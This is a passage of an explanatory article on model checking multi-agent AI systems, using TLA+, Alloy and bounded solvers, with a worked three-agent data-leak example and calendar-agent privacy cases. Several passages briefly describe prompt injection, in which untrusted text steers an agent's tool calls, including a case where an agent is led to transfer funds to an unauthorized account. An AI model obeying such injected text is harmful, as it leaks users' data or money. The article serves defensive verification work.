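# Model checking multi-agent AI systems for unsafe global states

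## What a model checker searches, and what makes a global state unsafe

Model checking finds design errors by computer. An engineer writes a finite description of a system, called the model, and a formula that should hold. A program called the model checker then searches every state the model can reach for one in which the formula fails. Edmund Clarke, Allen Emerson and Joseph Sifakis shared the 2007 Turing Award for founding the field. Engineers have used the method mostly on hardware, but also on network protocols and other designs in which many parts run at once.

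Several AI agents working together are a system of that kind. Model checking is attractive here because the engineer only has to describe what harm looks like, and the search finds a route to it if the model contains one. But the search can find a failure that nobody foresaw only if the model already contains everything the failure needs, and much of the difficulty with AI agents is deciding what that is.

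### Agents, tools and protocols

An AI agent is a language model that calls tools in a loop. Given a task, the model requests an action, such as reading a file or sending an email. Ordinary software carries out the request and returns the result, which the model uses to choose its next call. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attempts to verify such systems, defines an agent by its selection and sequencing of tool calls, and notes that these calls can have irreversible effects, such as an unauthorized payment or a misconfigured deployment. In a multi-agent system, several of these loops run at the same time and share files, messages and authority. One agent may write a file that another reads an hour later.

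An agent protocol is a published set of rules by which agents call tools or other agents. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) standardizes how an agent connects to tools and data sources. Anthropic introduced it in 2024, according to *MCP 2026 changes the rules* (Granados, 2026). Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google launched in April 2025, covers communication between agents. In A2A, an agent publishes a card that describes what it can do and how to reach it, and other agents read the card and hand it tasks without a human in between (Agentic AI Foundation, *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack*, 2026).

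Neither protocol describes the whole system. A2A does not describe what a remote agent calls inside its own process, according to another article from the Agentic AI Foundation, so a modeller needs another source for the agent's tools. MCP's July 2026 specification made the protocol's core stateless, according to the project's announcement (Model Context Protocol, 2026), so it now works by separate requests and responses. But the files and databases behind the tools still keep their contents between requests, so they belong in the model.

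Delegation is when one agent passes another a task and the authority to do it. The task and the authority can travel by different routes. In the shopping systems that Google Cloud and PayPal are building, agents talk over A2A, while another protocol, AP2, supplies the authorization to pay. A bridge is software that carries content or authority from one protocol or group of agents to another. Prompt injection is text from an untrusted source, such as a web page or an incoming email, that a language model treats as an instruction. It gives whoever wrote the text some influence over which tool the agent calls next.

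### Global states and the orders that lead to them

The *Chapter in Software Specification Methods* (2006) defines a state as an assignment of values to variables, and a step as a pair of states. With several agents, it helps to split up the variables. A local state is the memory, permissions, and pending messages that one agent or component holds at a given moment. The global state at any moment is all the local states together with everything the agents share.

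Suppose two purchasing agents, A and B, share an account that holds 100 euros, and each is assigned to buy something for 60. Each agent first copies the balance into its memory. It then pays if the copied balance is at least 60 and drops the purchase otherwise. Either way, it clears its memory and stops. A global state here consists of A's local state, B's local state and the balance. In the initial state, neither agent has started and the balance is 100.

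An action is a rule that says when a step may happen and how it changes the global state. In TLA+, a specification language that Leslie Lamport built on set theory and temporal logic, an action is a formula. Lamport, Matthews and colleagues, in *Specifying and Verifying Systems With TLA+*, explain the notation: a plain variable stands for its value before the step and a primed variable for its value after it. Paying, for agent A, would contain

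memoryA ≥ 60 ∧ balance′ = balance − 60

where the first half is the condition and the second half the effect. A full specification joins all the actions with "or", so that a step of the system is a step of any one of them.

Either agent may move first, so the model interleaves their actions, which happen one at a time in any order the conditions permit. Two agents with two steps each give six possible orders. In two of them, one agent finishes before the other starts, and the second agent reads a balance of 40 and drops its purchase. In the other four, both agents read 100 before either pays, and the account ends at −20 even though neither agent has broken its own rule. A model checker explores all six orders because a single test run follows only one, and which one depends on timing that the tester may not control.

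A nondeterministic choice is a point at which the model allows several next steps and the checker explores every one. Interleaving is one source of these choices, and the language model is another. Nobody can be certain which tool an agent will call after reading a given email, so the modeller can allow any call that the agent's permissions cover. These choices have no probabilities attached, so the checker explores unlikely calls as well as likely ones.

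A reachable state is a global state that some sequence of allowed actions leads to from the start. The account example has twelve, including one with a balance of −20 but none with a balance of 70. There are only twelve because the six possible orders of the four steps often lead to the same state, which the checker needs to examine only once. The number of reachable states still grows very fast with more agents and messages.

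### The unsafe predicate

An unsafe predicate is a formula that is true of exactly the global states that count as harmful. For the shared account, it could be balance < 0. Its negation, balance ≥ 0, is an invariant, a formula that must hold in every reachable state. If the invariant fails in a reachable state, the checker returns a counterexample, which is a sequence of steps from the start to that unsafe state.

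| Step | Agent A | Agent B | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | not started | not started | 100 |
| A reads | holds 100 | not started | 100 |
| B reads | holds 100 | holds 100 | 100 |
| A pays | finished | holds 100 | 40 |
| B pays | finished | finished | −20 |

The predicate refers only to the balance, not to out-of-date copies or two agents acting at once, so somebody who had never heard of that kind of error could have written it. The model checker's search reveals how the error happens.

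### Safety and liveness

An invariant is the simplest case of a safety property, a claim that nothing bad happens. A liveness property is a claim that something good eventually happens, such as every delegated task getting an answer. Lamport brought the two terms into the study of concurrent programs in 1977. If a run violates a safety property, some finite beginning of the run already contains the violation, and nothing that happens afterwards can repair it. No finite beginning is enough to violate a liveness property, because a task that is still waiting might get its answer later.

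A property with a deadline is a safety property. "A human approves the payment eventually" is liveness, but "a human approves it within ten steps" is safety, because by step ten the approval has either happened or not. Some safety properties concern the order of events, so they can't be checked on a single state as it stands. Dantas and colleagues give the example that authentication must precede data access. If the modeller adds a variable that records whether authentication has taken place, the property becomes an ordinary invariant.

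Liveness is harder to check than safety. A counterexample must be an infinite run in which the desired event never happens, and the model usually also needs a fairness condition to exclude runs in which an agent is always able to move but never gets its turn. Alloy, a second modelling language, represents infinite runs as "lasso traces", finite sequences whose last state loops back to an earlier one. Checking for unsafe global states requires neither infinite runs nor fairness conditions, because reaching such a state violates a safety property and a finite path is enough to show it.

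### Visiting states one by one

TLC, the standard model checker for TLA+, is an explicit-state checker, which means it generates the reachable states individually. *Model Checking TLA+ Specifications* (Yu, Manolios and Lamport, 1999) describes the procedure. TLC generates every initial state, checks each against the invariant, and puts them all into a set of seen states and a queue. It then takes the state at the front of the queue and computes every next state that any action allows. TLC checks each next state that is new. If the state passes, TLC adds it to the set, with a pointer to the state it came from, and to the back of the queue. If it fails, TLC follows the pointers back to an initial state and prints the path. TLC also reports deadlock, a state with no possible next step, unless the user turns that check off.

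TLC takes all states one step from the start off the queue before any that are two steps away, so the first path it finds to a state is also a shortest one, as the TLA+ documentation points out. Short counterexamples are much easier to read. To save space, TLC keeps only a 64-bit fingerprint of each state in its set of seen states. Two different states could share a fingerprint, and TLC would then skip the second, but this is unlikely.

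The search ends only if the number of reachable states is finite, and most specifications do not guarantee that. The example that Yu and colleagues use allows any number of processors and message queues of any length. To check it, they fix three processors, set a numerical parameter to 5, and limit each queue to three messages. Limits like these form the bound, which for AI agents might be three agents, two documents and an inbox of three messages. TLC also cannot try every integer. *Model Checkers*, a page in the documentation for Quint, another specification language, shows a payment amount restricted to 1, 2, 100 or 999. The length of a run needs no limit, because TLC continues until it finds no new states.

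Even a model with small bounds can take a lot of work to check. Lamport and colleagues report on checking a cache coherence protocol, the rules that keep several processors' copies of the same memory in agreement, for a chip known internally as EV7. The largest instances they could feasibly check had three processors, one cache line and two data values. These had about 12 million distinct reachable states and at first took several days to check.

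### Handing whole runs to a solver

The alternative is to write down what it would mean for a bad run to exist and let a solver look for one. A solver is a program that takes a set of constraints and either finds values that satisfy them all or reports that there are none. Write s₀, s₁, …, sₖ for the global states along a run of k steps. The constraints are then

Init(s₀) ∧ Next(s₀, s₁) ∧ … ∧ Next(sₖ₋₁, sₖ) ∧ (Unsafe(s₀) ∨ … ∨ Unsafe(sₖ))

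Any solution to the formula is a counterexample, meaning a run that starts in an initial state, follows some action at each step, and includes at least one unsafe state. *BMCMT*, by Konnov, Kukovec and Tran, applied this approach to TLA+ specifications using an SMT solver, which handles arithmetic and other theories as well as plain logic. In preliminary experiments, it scaled better than TLC when parameter values were large.

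In an example from Quint's documentation, a variable x starts at 0 and goes up by 1 at each step, and the invariant is that x never equals 2. For two steps, the constraints are x₀ = 0, x₁ = x₀ + 1, x₂ = x₁ + 1 and x₂ = 2. The solver finds the values 0, 1, 2, which are the counterexample. With a limit of one step, the same checker finds no violation.

Here "finite" applies to the length of the run rather than the range of values. The solver can handle a number from a range too large for TLC to list, but someone has to fix how many steps the run can take. Apalache, the SMT-based checker that Quint uses, stops at ten steps by default. The overdraft in the account example takes four steps, so a search limited to three would have missed it.

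Alloy also relies on solvers and is well suited to describing structure, such as who can read which file and which agent reports to which. It describes a system as sets of objects and relations between them, and the user sets a scope, which is the maximum number of objects of each type. The analyzer turns the question into a formula over yes-or-no variables, since listing every case would be impractical even at small scopes. One relation between five objects and five others has 25 possible pairs, which gives 2²⁵ (about 33 million) possible values, and a design with five such relations has around 10³⁷. Alloy 6 added objects and relations that change over time, with a default run length of ten steps.

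The two approaches now overlap somewhat. Alloy 6 can drop the limit on steps if the user installs a suitable solver, because the scopes already keep the number of states finite. Its documentation recommends this only for small models on which the bounded search no longer finds anything. TLA+'s *Apalache Symbolic Model Checker* also lists a way for Apalache to cover runs of any length, if the user supplies an invariant strong enough that every step preserves it.

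### What the modeller leaves out and what the modeller supplies

Testing runs the real system on chosen cases. So does red-teaming, in which people or programs play the attacker and try to make the system misbehave. Any failure that either method finds is real, which is a considerable advantage. A model checker works on a description of the system, which may allow behavior that the real system never shows, so the checker may report a spurious counterexample, a trace that the real system would never follow.

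A model checker can find cases that nobody thought of beforehand. Lamport and colleagues found that the error traces from the EV7 work "often exhibited corner cases not considered by the designers", and the verification team began turning those traces into tests for its hardware simulator. TLC found roughly nine in ten of the about 70 errors in the specification, but most of the 70 were introduced when an engineer translated the informal design documents into TLA+. Only five were errors in the design or its implementation. TLC found one of these directly, and simulator tests built on its traces found the other four. This is decent evidence that exhaustive search finds cases people miss, but the EV7's components follow much stricter rules than a language model does.

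The modeller does not list attacks but must still specify the rest of the model. ahelwer.ca's *TLA⁺ is more than a DSL for breadth-first search* (2024) describes the recipe as newcomers tend to understand it: define the variables, their initial values, the actions that change them, and the invariants. (The title objects to the view that this is all TLA+ is.) The modeller must also set the bounds. Any of these choices can hide a failure. If no action lets an agent read an incoming email, no search will find a prompt injection that arrives by email, however long it runs. If the unsafe predicate covers only overdrafts, a payment to the wrong person passes every check.

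Problems caused by bounds are harder to notice, because the checker reports success even when a larger instance would reveal a bug. Before TLC existed, Lamport and colleagues found a bug in the protocol of an earlier processor, the EV6, while writing a proof by hand. The simplest scenario that showed the bug needed four processors, two memory locations and more than fifteen messages, and they believed an instance of that size had too many states for any model checker to search exhaustively.

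## A three-agent leak found by search

Suppose a company runs three AI agents that share a note and a public web page. This example is invented and small enough to check by hand, but systems in use have failed in the same way. Researchers have also published a similar model for a calendar agent.

The first agent, a reader, may read a secret, write it to the shared note and label the note private. The second, a summariser, shortens the note and loses the label. The third, a publisher, posts any note that has no private label. The reader and publisher both handle labels correctly, and the summariser's fault looks minor to anyone who only reads its summaries.

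### Variables and actions

Three variables make up the global state:

- whether the reader has read the secret (no or yes)
- the note (none, labelled or unlabelled)
- the public page (clean or leaked)

These give 2 × 3 × 2 = 12 combinations. At the start, the reader has not read the secret, there is no note, and the page is clean. The unsafe predicate is page = leaked.

The model leaves out almost everything else, including the words of the secret and whatever happens inside the language models. Lamport writes in *A High-Level View of TLA+* that no model describes a real system with complete accuracy, and that a model describes some aspect of a system for some purpose. The purpose here is to follow the secret from the reader to the page. In the model, the reader writes only about the secret, so every note contains it and posting an unlabelled note always causes a leak.

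Four actions change the state:

| Action | Condition | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Read | the reader has not read the secret | the reader has read it |
| Write | the reader has read the secret | the note is labelled |
| Summarise | the note is labelled | the note is unlabelled |
| Post | the note is unlabelled | the page is leaked |

Write has no condition on the note, so the reader can overwrite an old note with a fresh, labelled one. In TLA+ the whole model fits on less than a page:

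```
---- MODULE NoteLeak ----
VARIABLES hasRead, note, page

Init == hasRead = "no" /\ note = "none" /\ page = "clean"

Read ==      /\ hasRead = "no"
             /\ hasRead' = "yes"
             /\ UNCHANGED <<note, page>>

Write ==     /\ hasRead = "yes"
             /\ note' = "labelled"
             /\ UNCHANGED <<hasRead, page>>

Summarise == /\ note = "labelled"
             /\ note' = "unlabelled"
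             /\ UNCHANGED <<hasRead, page>>

Post ==      /\ note = "unlabelled"
             /\ page' = "leaked"
             /\ UNCHANGED <<hasRead, note>>

Next == Read \/ Write \/ Summarise \/ Post

NoLeak == page # "leaked"
====
```

The symbol `/\` means "and", `\/` means "or", and `#` means "is not equal to". NoLeak is the invariant.

The UNCHANGED lines are what Practical Alloy's *Behavioral modeling*, a textbook chapter, calls frame conditions. The chapter explains that in Alloy, a variable can take any value after an action that has no frame condition for it. If Read had none for the page, an Alloy version of this model would produce a spurious counterexample, with a "leak" in the first step, before the reader had written anything. TLA+ instead raises an error when an action doesn't fully specify the next state.

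### Searching the states

From the initial state only Read is possible. After that only Write is possible, since there is no note yet to summarise or post. The search continues in this way until it finds no new states, and it reaches six:

| Fewest steps from the start | Last action | Secret read | Note | Page |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | no | none | clean |
| 1 | Read | yes | none | clean |
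| 2 | Write | yes | labelled | clean |
| 3 | Summarise | yes | unlabelled | clean |
| 4 | Post | yes | unlabelled | leaked |
| 5 | Write | yes | labelled | leaked |

The leak appears after four steps. TLC would stop there and print the first five rows as its counterexample, generating the sixth state only if the user had set it to continue. The sixth state exists only because the reader may write a second note after the leak. If Write required that no note exist yet, five states would be reachable and the leak would still take four steps.

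The other six combinations are unreachable. In five of them, there is a note or a leaked page even though the reader has never read the secret. In the sixth, the page has leaked but there is no note, which can't happen because no action deletes notes.

The overdraft in the shared account depended on the order in which two agents acted. Timing hardly matters for this leak, because each action creates the condition for the next. Ordinary testing of all three agents together would probably find it, and a careful person might find it by hand. Testing each agent separately could easily miss it, because someone testing the summariser has no reason to look at the public page.

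### The same search as a formula

A solver can look for the same leak. The constraints for a run of k steps are those given for the shared account, except that the unsafe state has to come last:

Init(s₀) ∧ Next(s₀, s₁) ∧ … ∧ Next(sₖ₋₁, sₖ) ∧ Unsafe(sₖ)

Here Unsafe(s) means the page is leaked in state s. The search starts at k = 0 and raises k by one each time there is no solution. *Symbolic Model Checking without BDDs* (Biere, Cimatti and colleagues, 1999) introduced this method. Its formula has a solution exactly when a counterexample of length k exists, so the first solution found gives a shortest counterexample.

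For the three agents:

- **k = 0.** Init requires a clean page in s₀ and Unsafe requires a leaked one. There is no solution.
- **k = 1.** Only Read is possible in s₀, so the page is still clean in s₁. There is no solution.
- **k = 2.** Only Write is possible in s₁. In s₂ the note is labelled and the page is clean, so there is no solution.
- **k = 3.** The third step is either Summarise or a second Write. Neither changes the page, so there is no solution.
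- **k = 4.** If the third step was Summarise, the fourth can be Post, and the page is leaked in s₄. This is a solution, and it is the only one of this length.

The solver works with yes-or-no variables. Each state needs four: one for whether the reader has read the secret, one for the page, and two for the note, which has three possible values. A constraint excludes the unused fourth pattern of the note's two variables. A run of four steps has five states, so the solver has to find values for 20 variables. There are about a million ways to set them, and exactly one satisfies the formula.

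*Bounded Model Checking* (Biere, Cimatti and colleagues, 2003) works through an even smaller example. Two processes share a resource, and each has one bit that is 1 while it is using the resource. The unsafe state is 11, when both use it at once. In the correct design, no run leads to 11, even though it is one of the four possible combinations. The paper then adds a faulty step from 10 to 11, and at k = 2 the formula has the solution 00, 10, 11.

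If a model has no counterexample, a search that raises k one step at a time never ends by itself. Biere and colleagues define the reachability diameter as the smallest number of steps within which every reachable state can appear. If the solver finds no violation of a property like NoLeak up to that length, no run of any length violates it. The diameter of the three-agent model is 5, the largest number in the first column of the table of states.

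### Leaving something out

Small changes to the model change the answer:

| Model | Combinations | Reachable | Shortest leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 12 | 6 | 4 steps |
| No Summarise action | 12 | 3 | none |
| The note cannot be unlabelled | 8 | 3 | none |
| The summariser keeps labels | 12 | 3 | none |
| The summariser keeps labels, with a shared cache | 24 | 7 | 3 steps |

Suppose the modeller leaves the summariser out of the model, perhaps because it only shortens text and seems irrelevant to security. The reader reads, writes a labelled note, and can then only write it again. Three states are reachable, and the page is clean in all of them. The diameter is 2, so a search to k = 2 proves that this model never leaks. The proof is correct, but the real system still has a summariser and still leaks. A larger bound or a better solver would not find the leak, because the summariser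 is not in the model.

TLC counts how often it uses each action, and these counts can hint at this mistake. *Model Checking Results Page*, a help page for the TLA+ Toolbox, describes the mistake as an action that is not possible when it should be, so the model misses states that the real system reaches. The page notes that the mistake violates no safety property. But a count of zero usually means that something is wrong with the specification. Here the count for Post would be zero, because no note ever loses its label.

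The hint is weak, though, because Post also has a count of zero when the summariser really does keep labels, and in that case zero is the correct result. In a more realistic model, the reader might also write harmless notes without a label. The publisher would post those, so Post would have a nonzero count and nothing in the statistics would point to the missing summariser.

A modeller can also check an invariant that ought to fail. Informal Systems' tutorial *‘Hello world’ using TLC* does this with two processes, Alice and Bob, on a network that can lose and reorder messages. Bob becomes happy if he receives "hello" and then "world". To find a run in which that happens, the tutorial gives TLC the invariant that Bob is never happy, and TLC returns a six-state trace that ends with Bob happy. For the three agents, the modeller could check the invariant that the note is never unlabelled. If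 TLC finds no violation, then labels never disappear in the model, and the modeller can ask whether that is true of the real agents. The check takes almost no effort, but a modeller would only think of running it if they already suspected the labels.

A missing value is worse than a missing action. Suppose the note variable has only two values, none and labelled, because the designers assumed that every note would carry a label. The model now has 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations. Even if the modeller remembers to include the summariser, its action cannot produce an unlabelled note, so it can only leave the note unchanged. Again three states are reachable and none of them is unsafe. The unsafe predicate can still be stated, since "leaked" is still a possible value for the page, but the model cannot represent how the real leak happens.

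The same simplification can cause a false alarm instead. If the values are just "no note" and "note", and the modeller lets the publisher post any note, four of the eight combinations are reachable and a leak appears after three steps (Read, Write, Post). That counterexample is spurious, because the real publisher would refuse a note that still had its label. The checker would also still find it after the summariser was repaired, so the engineers would be looking for a leak they had already fixed.

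Alloy can miss this leak because it considers only infinite runs. Suppose each of the four actions can happen only once. After Post nothing more is possible, so Alloy excludes the run that leaks the secret and finds no counterexample, even though the model allows the leak in four steps. Practical Alloy recommends adding a "stutter" action, in which nothing changes, so that every finite run can extend to an infinite one. It also recommends starting with an empty run command, which requests any run. Without the stutter action, Alloy would find none, and the modeller would know that the check had passed only because there were no runs to check. TLC avoids this problem because it checks the invariant on each state as soon as it generates it.

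### Repairing the summariser and adding a cache

Suppose the engineers fix the summariser so that it keeps labels. In the model, the effect of Summarise changes from "the note is unlabelled" to "the note is labelled". Three states are now reachable, and none of them is a leak. This time the leak is gone from the real system as well.

These are the same three states that were reachable when the modeller forgot the summariser. The checker reports "3 distinct states, no error" both for a repaired system and for a model that leaves out the summariser, so anyone relying on the result has to read the model too.

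Some time later the engineers add a shared cache to save repeated work. The reader may store in it what it has read, and the publisher may post from it. Nobody thought of putting labels on cached items. The model needs one new variable, the cache, which is empty or filled, and two new actions:

| Action | Condition | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Fill | the reader has read the secret | the cache is filled |
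| PostCached | the cache is filled | the page is leaked |

The new variable doubles the number of combinations to 24, of which seven are reachable. One is the initial state. In the other six, the reader has read the secret, and the note is either absent or labelled. Each of these two cases allows three combinations of cache and page: an empty cache with a clean page, a filled cache with a clean page, or a filled cache with a leaked page.

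The shortest leak now takes three steps, Read, Fill, PostCached, and involves neither the note nor the summariser. The bounded formula has no solution for k = 0, 1 or 2 but has one for k = 3. A test that replayed the old leak would have passed despite the new one. The modeller did not have to change the unsafe predicate, because it refers to the page and not to how the secret gets there.

But the search finds the new leak only if someone updates the model. If the engineers add the cache to the system but not to the model, TLC still reports three states and no error, which is no longer true of the system.

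### How much of the leak the modeller wrote down

The search found both leaks without anyone having written them down. The original model has four separate rules and a predicate about the page, and the search found the order of rules that takes the secret from the reader through the summariser to the page. All four rules are necessary for this leak. Removing Read leaves one reachable state, removing Write leaves two, removing Summarise leaves three and removing Post leaves four, and the page is not leaked in any of them.

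I think the search deserves only limited credit in the example as it stands, because somebody who writes "the summariser loses the label" has already noticed the fault that matters, and the rest is easy. But the modeller doesn't have to know that much. Summarise could instead choose the label nondeterministically, so that any existing note may come out labelled or unlabelled. Six of the 12 combinations are still reachable and the leak still takes four steps, but now the modeller only has to avoid assuming that the summariser keeps labels.

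If the real summariser keeps labels, the permissive model still leaks in four steps, and the counterexample is spurious. To rule out that counterexample, the modeller needs a reason to believe that labels survive, such as ordinary code that copies the label across without involving the language model. An instruction in the summariser's prompt would be a weaker reason.

A permissive model of the summariser would also have missed the second leak, because the checker can try every value of the note but can't put the secret into a cache that isn't in the model. The modeller therefore needs to know which files, caches and channels an agent can reach, but the search can still be useful if the modeller knows little about how the agent will behave.

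## Writing the predicate for an unsafe outcome

In the three-agent example, the unsafe predicate was a single condition, page = leaked. It could be that short because the model had a variable for whether the secret was on the page. For a real system, somebody first has to decide what counts as harm and then add variables to the model that record it.

A predicate can describe a loss, such as private data reaching an outsider or money going to the wrong person. It can also describe a route to the loss, such as an agent calling the email tool after the calendar tool. The route is often easier to think of because the last incident followed it, but searching for the loss finds more of the ways it can happen.

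### The loss and the route

*Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) gives an example of a rule about the order of actions, in which a system must not write to the network after it has read a file. This rule is a poor description of harm because it forbids some harmless behavior and permits some harmful behavior. An agent that reads a public price list and then places an order breaks the rule without hurting anyone. An agent that learns a secret from a message instead of a file can pass it on without breaking the rule.

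A predicate that describes the route to a leak can miss a leak that happens another way, as the three-agent example shows. After the first leak, an engineer might define the unsafe outcome as "the publisher posts a note that the summariser has shortened". In the original model, a search for this finds the leak in four steps, as before. In the model with the repaired summariser and the shared cache, the page is leaked in two of the seven reachable states, but the publisher never posts a note. A search for the route therefore misses the new leak, which a search for page = leaked finds in three steps.

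Dantas and colleagues describe a study of real agents that use tools to carry out transactions. Even with 94% of unsafe actions blocked, the agents in most settings completed fewer than 5% of tasks correctly and without a safety violation, because they kept finding other unsafe ways to act. The study was about blocking actions in running agents, but a predicate that lists forbidden actions has the same weakness.

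For private data, the loss can take this general form:

Leak ≡ ∃ d ∈ Data, p ∈ People : d ∈ knows[p] ∧ p ∉ mayKnow[d]

Here knows[p] is the set of items that person p has received, and mayKnow[d] is the set of people allowed to have item d. The formula doesn't mention any tool, agent or channel, so it stays the same when engineers add one. But every action that shows something to a person has to update that person's knows set, or the search will miss leaks through that action.

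Rules about routes are still useful for enforcement, because a guard in a running system monitors tool calls and has to intervene before the loss happens. In the model, the guard's rule belongs in the condition of an action, and the predicate should still describe the loss. The search then tests whether the rule prevents the loss.

### From stakeholders to a formula

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method for working out what can go wrong in a system. Safety engineers use it for aircraft and autonomous vehicles, and they apply it to the interactions between parts more than to the failure of any one part. Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, adapt it to AI agents in five steps:

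1. List the stakeholders, including people the system affects only indirectly.
2. Write down what each of them values.
3. Turn each value around into a loss.
4. Work out which behaviors of the system could lead to each loss.
5. Decide which losses are important enough to address, and write requirements for them.

Their example is an agent that resolves clashes in a user's calendar and can list events, update an event and send email. The user adds an "STD treatment appointment" at noon, which clashes with a work meeting with Bob. The agent offers to move the meeting to 3 PM, and the user agrees. The agent then emails colleagues about the change and reveals the appointment. No attacker is involved, and the agent uses only tools it is supposed to use. Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026) make the general point in *Local Allow, Global Deny* that steps that are each permitted can together break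 a policy.

Doshi and colleagues derive two requirements for this agent and refine each into a specification precise enough to check:

| Loss | Requirement | Specification |
|---|---|---|
| The user's private information leaks | Notification emails contain only essential event details, and nothing private unless the user authorizes it | Event details are private to non-attendees, and anything derived from them is at least as private. No email contains data private to its recipient |
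| Attendees hear about a change late | After updating an event, the agent promptly notifies all other attendees | Each update is directly followed by one email to every attendee |

The table defines the privacy loss as any leak of private information, but its requirement and specification cover only email. The agent could instead use its update tool to write the reason for the change into the description of Bob's meeting, where Bob would read it. The user would then suffer the loss even though no email contained anything private.

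Doshi and colleagues built an Alloy model containing execution steps, tools and messages, with labels for confidentiality and integrity. The predicate, `private_leak`, is true if private data reaches an unauthorized tool. The paper describes the predicate in words and includes no Alloy code. The model represents policies as steps that must happen at certain points, such as asking the user to confirm before private data goes to an untrusted destination.

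Without policies, the Alloy Analyzer quickly found counterexamples, such as a run that put private data in an external email. With the policies added, it found no violation for the given tools, and safe runs were still possible. In one, the agent creates an event, reschedules it and emails the participants without leaking anything.

The remaining safe runs matter because an agent could avoid leaking by email if it never sent any. One conservative policy in the paper blocks all email once the agent has listed events. An agent that lists events to find a clash could then never send the notice needed to meet the attendees' requirement.

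Doshi and colleagues call these results preliminary. They describe the search as exhaustive over bounded traces but don't report the bound, so a reader can't tell how many steps or objects it covered. The policies' success also follows partly from how the predicate is defined. If a policy blocks private data from reaching unauthorized tools, and the predicate describes that same flow, the check mostly confirms that the policy covers every tool in the model. That is useful, but it depends on correct labels. In the calendar story, the hard part is recognizing that a phrase in a draft email comes from the private appointment, but in the model the phrase is already correctly labeled. The team proposed that MCP servers supply such labels, and planned to build an engine that enforces the policies on real tool calls.

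### Thirty properties for any multi-agent system

STPA starts from one application and its stakeholders. Allegrini, Shreekumar and Celik (2025), in *Formalizing the Safety, Security, and Functional Properties of Agentic AI Systems*, instead start from the machinery that many multi-agent systems share. They model a host agent, which splits a user's request into subtasks and passes them to other agents over A2A or to tools over MCP. A separate model follows a single subtask from creation through dispatch, retries and completion or failure. They wrote 30 properties for the two models:

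| Kind | Host agent | Task lifecycle |
|---|---|---|
| Liveness | 6 | 6 |
| Safety | 5 | 5 |
| Completeness | 1 | 0 |
| Fairness | 2 | 0 |
| Reachability | 2 | 0 |
| Transition constraints | 0 | 3 |
| Total | 16 | 14 |

The properties are in temporal logic, which adds operators about time to ordinary logic. AG means "in every state of every run", AF means "sooner or later on every run", and EF means "at some point on at least one run". Two of the host agent's properties, slightly simplified, are

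AG(Request → AF Response)

AG(Invoke(e) → Validated(e))

The liveness property requires that every request eventually gets a response. The safety property allows the host to invoke an outside agent or tool only if it has passed validation. Allegrini and colleagues assume that the validation module works correctly.

These are sensible requirements for software that coordinates agents, but none of the 30 properties refers to lost money or leaked data. In the paper's example, a prompt injection makes a financial planner's transaction agent transfer funds to an unauthorized account. All 30 properties can still hold after this transfer if the agent and its banking tool have both passed validation and the host invokes every subtask in the right order.

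The paper's formula for completeness also doesn't match its English definition. The paper defines completeness as a guarantee that the system will find a valid plan if one exists. The formula only requires every request to lead to a clarification or a plan, and the plan doesn't have to be valid.

Allegrini and colleagues don't report running a model checker on these properties, which might have exposed conflicts between them. One property requires every subtask in the dispatching state to reach the in-progress state eventually. Another requires a cancelled subtask to stay cancelled forever. In the paper, users can cancel "at various points". If dispatching is one of those points, the two properties can't both hold, and a checker would find the conflict within a few steps. Allegrini and colleagues leave automatically deriving models from code to future work, so for now somebody has to write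 the model of each real system by hand.

### Harms that depend on order

Some harms can't be detected from a single state unless the modeller adds information to it. For example, a rule might require that one email to every attendee directly follow a calendar update. A state containing only the calendar and the inboxes doesn't record whether the email came directly after the update.

The modeller can add a variable `owed`, the set of people still waiting for a notice. Updating an event adds its attendees to `owed`, and emailing a person removes that person. It is unsafe for the agent to do anything else while `owed` is not empty. A second variable can record whether the agent has done so.

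An agent could still get around this version by updating an event and then stopping, so the unsafe predicate must also include any state in which the agent has finished and `owed` is not empty.

### Harms that only show when comparing two runs

Suppose the calendar agent's email no longer mentions the noon appointment and contains only a proposed time. Bob can meet at 3 PM or 4 PM, and both slots are free. The agent proposes 4 PM if the appointment is medical and 3 PM otherwise.

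Bob can learn something private from the email if he knows the agent's habits, even though the email copies nothing from the appointment. An agent that always proposes 4 PM would send the same email and reveal nothing private. Detecting the leak therefore requires comparing a run in which the appointment is medical with one in which it isn't.

The scheduling example violates noninterference, which *Secure Information Flow by Self-Composition* (Barthe, D'Argenio and Rezk, 2004) defines as the requirement that public outputs do not depend on secret inputs. An ordinary property specifies which individual runs are allowed. Clarkson and Schneider call a property of a whole set of runs a hyperproperty. No ordinary property can express noninterference in this example. It would have to allow both the run that proposes 3 PM and the run that proposes 4 PM, since each could come from an agent that leaks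 nothing. It would then also allow the agent that leaks by choosing between them.

Self-composition turns this comparison into a search that an ordinary checker can do. The modeller makes two copies of the system, with states s and t, and starts them with the same public inputs but possibly different secrets. For runs of k steps, the constraints are

Init(s₀) ∧ Init(t₀) ∧ public(s₀) = public(t₀)
∧ Next(s₀, s₁) ∧ … ∧ Next(sₖ₋₁, sₖ)
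∧ Next(t₀, t₁) ∧ … ∧ Next(tₖ₋₁, tₖ)
∧ (seen(s₀) ≠ seen(t₀) ∨ … ∨ seen(sₖ) ≠ seen(tₖ))

Here public(s) is the input that outsiders may know, and seen(s) is what they observe. In the example, public(s) is the list of free slots and seen(s) is the email to Bob. The solver finds a leak at k = 1. Both copies have the same free slots, but the appointment is medical in one and ordinary in the other, and the emails differ.

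Putting the free slots in public(s) lets the agent's proposal depend on them, which it must for the agent to be useful. *Temporal Logics for Hyperproperties* (Clarkson, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2014) treats a password checker the same way. The checker must reveal whether a password is correct, so the formula compares only runs that agree on that answer. The paper also gives a formula that limits a leak to n bits, for a deterministic program and a uniformly distributed secret. It requires that among any 2ⁿ + 1 runs with the same public inputs, at least two look the same from outside. The calendar agent can propose only two times, so at least two of any three such runs have the same proposal, and its choice of time reveals at most one bit.

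#### Permissive models and two-run comparisons

For ordinary invariants, a permissive model, such as the summariser that may or may not keep labels, may produce false alarms by allowing unsafe runs that the real system can't have. But if the model covers everything the agents can do and has no unsafe run, the real system has none either.

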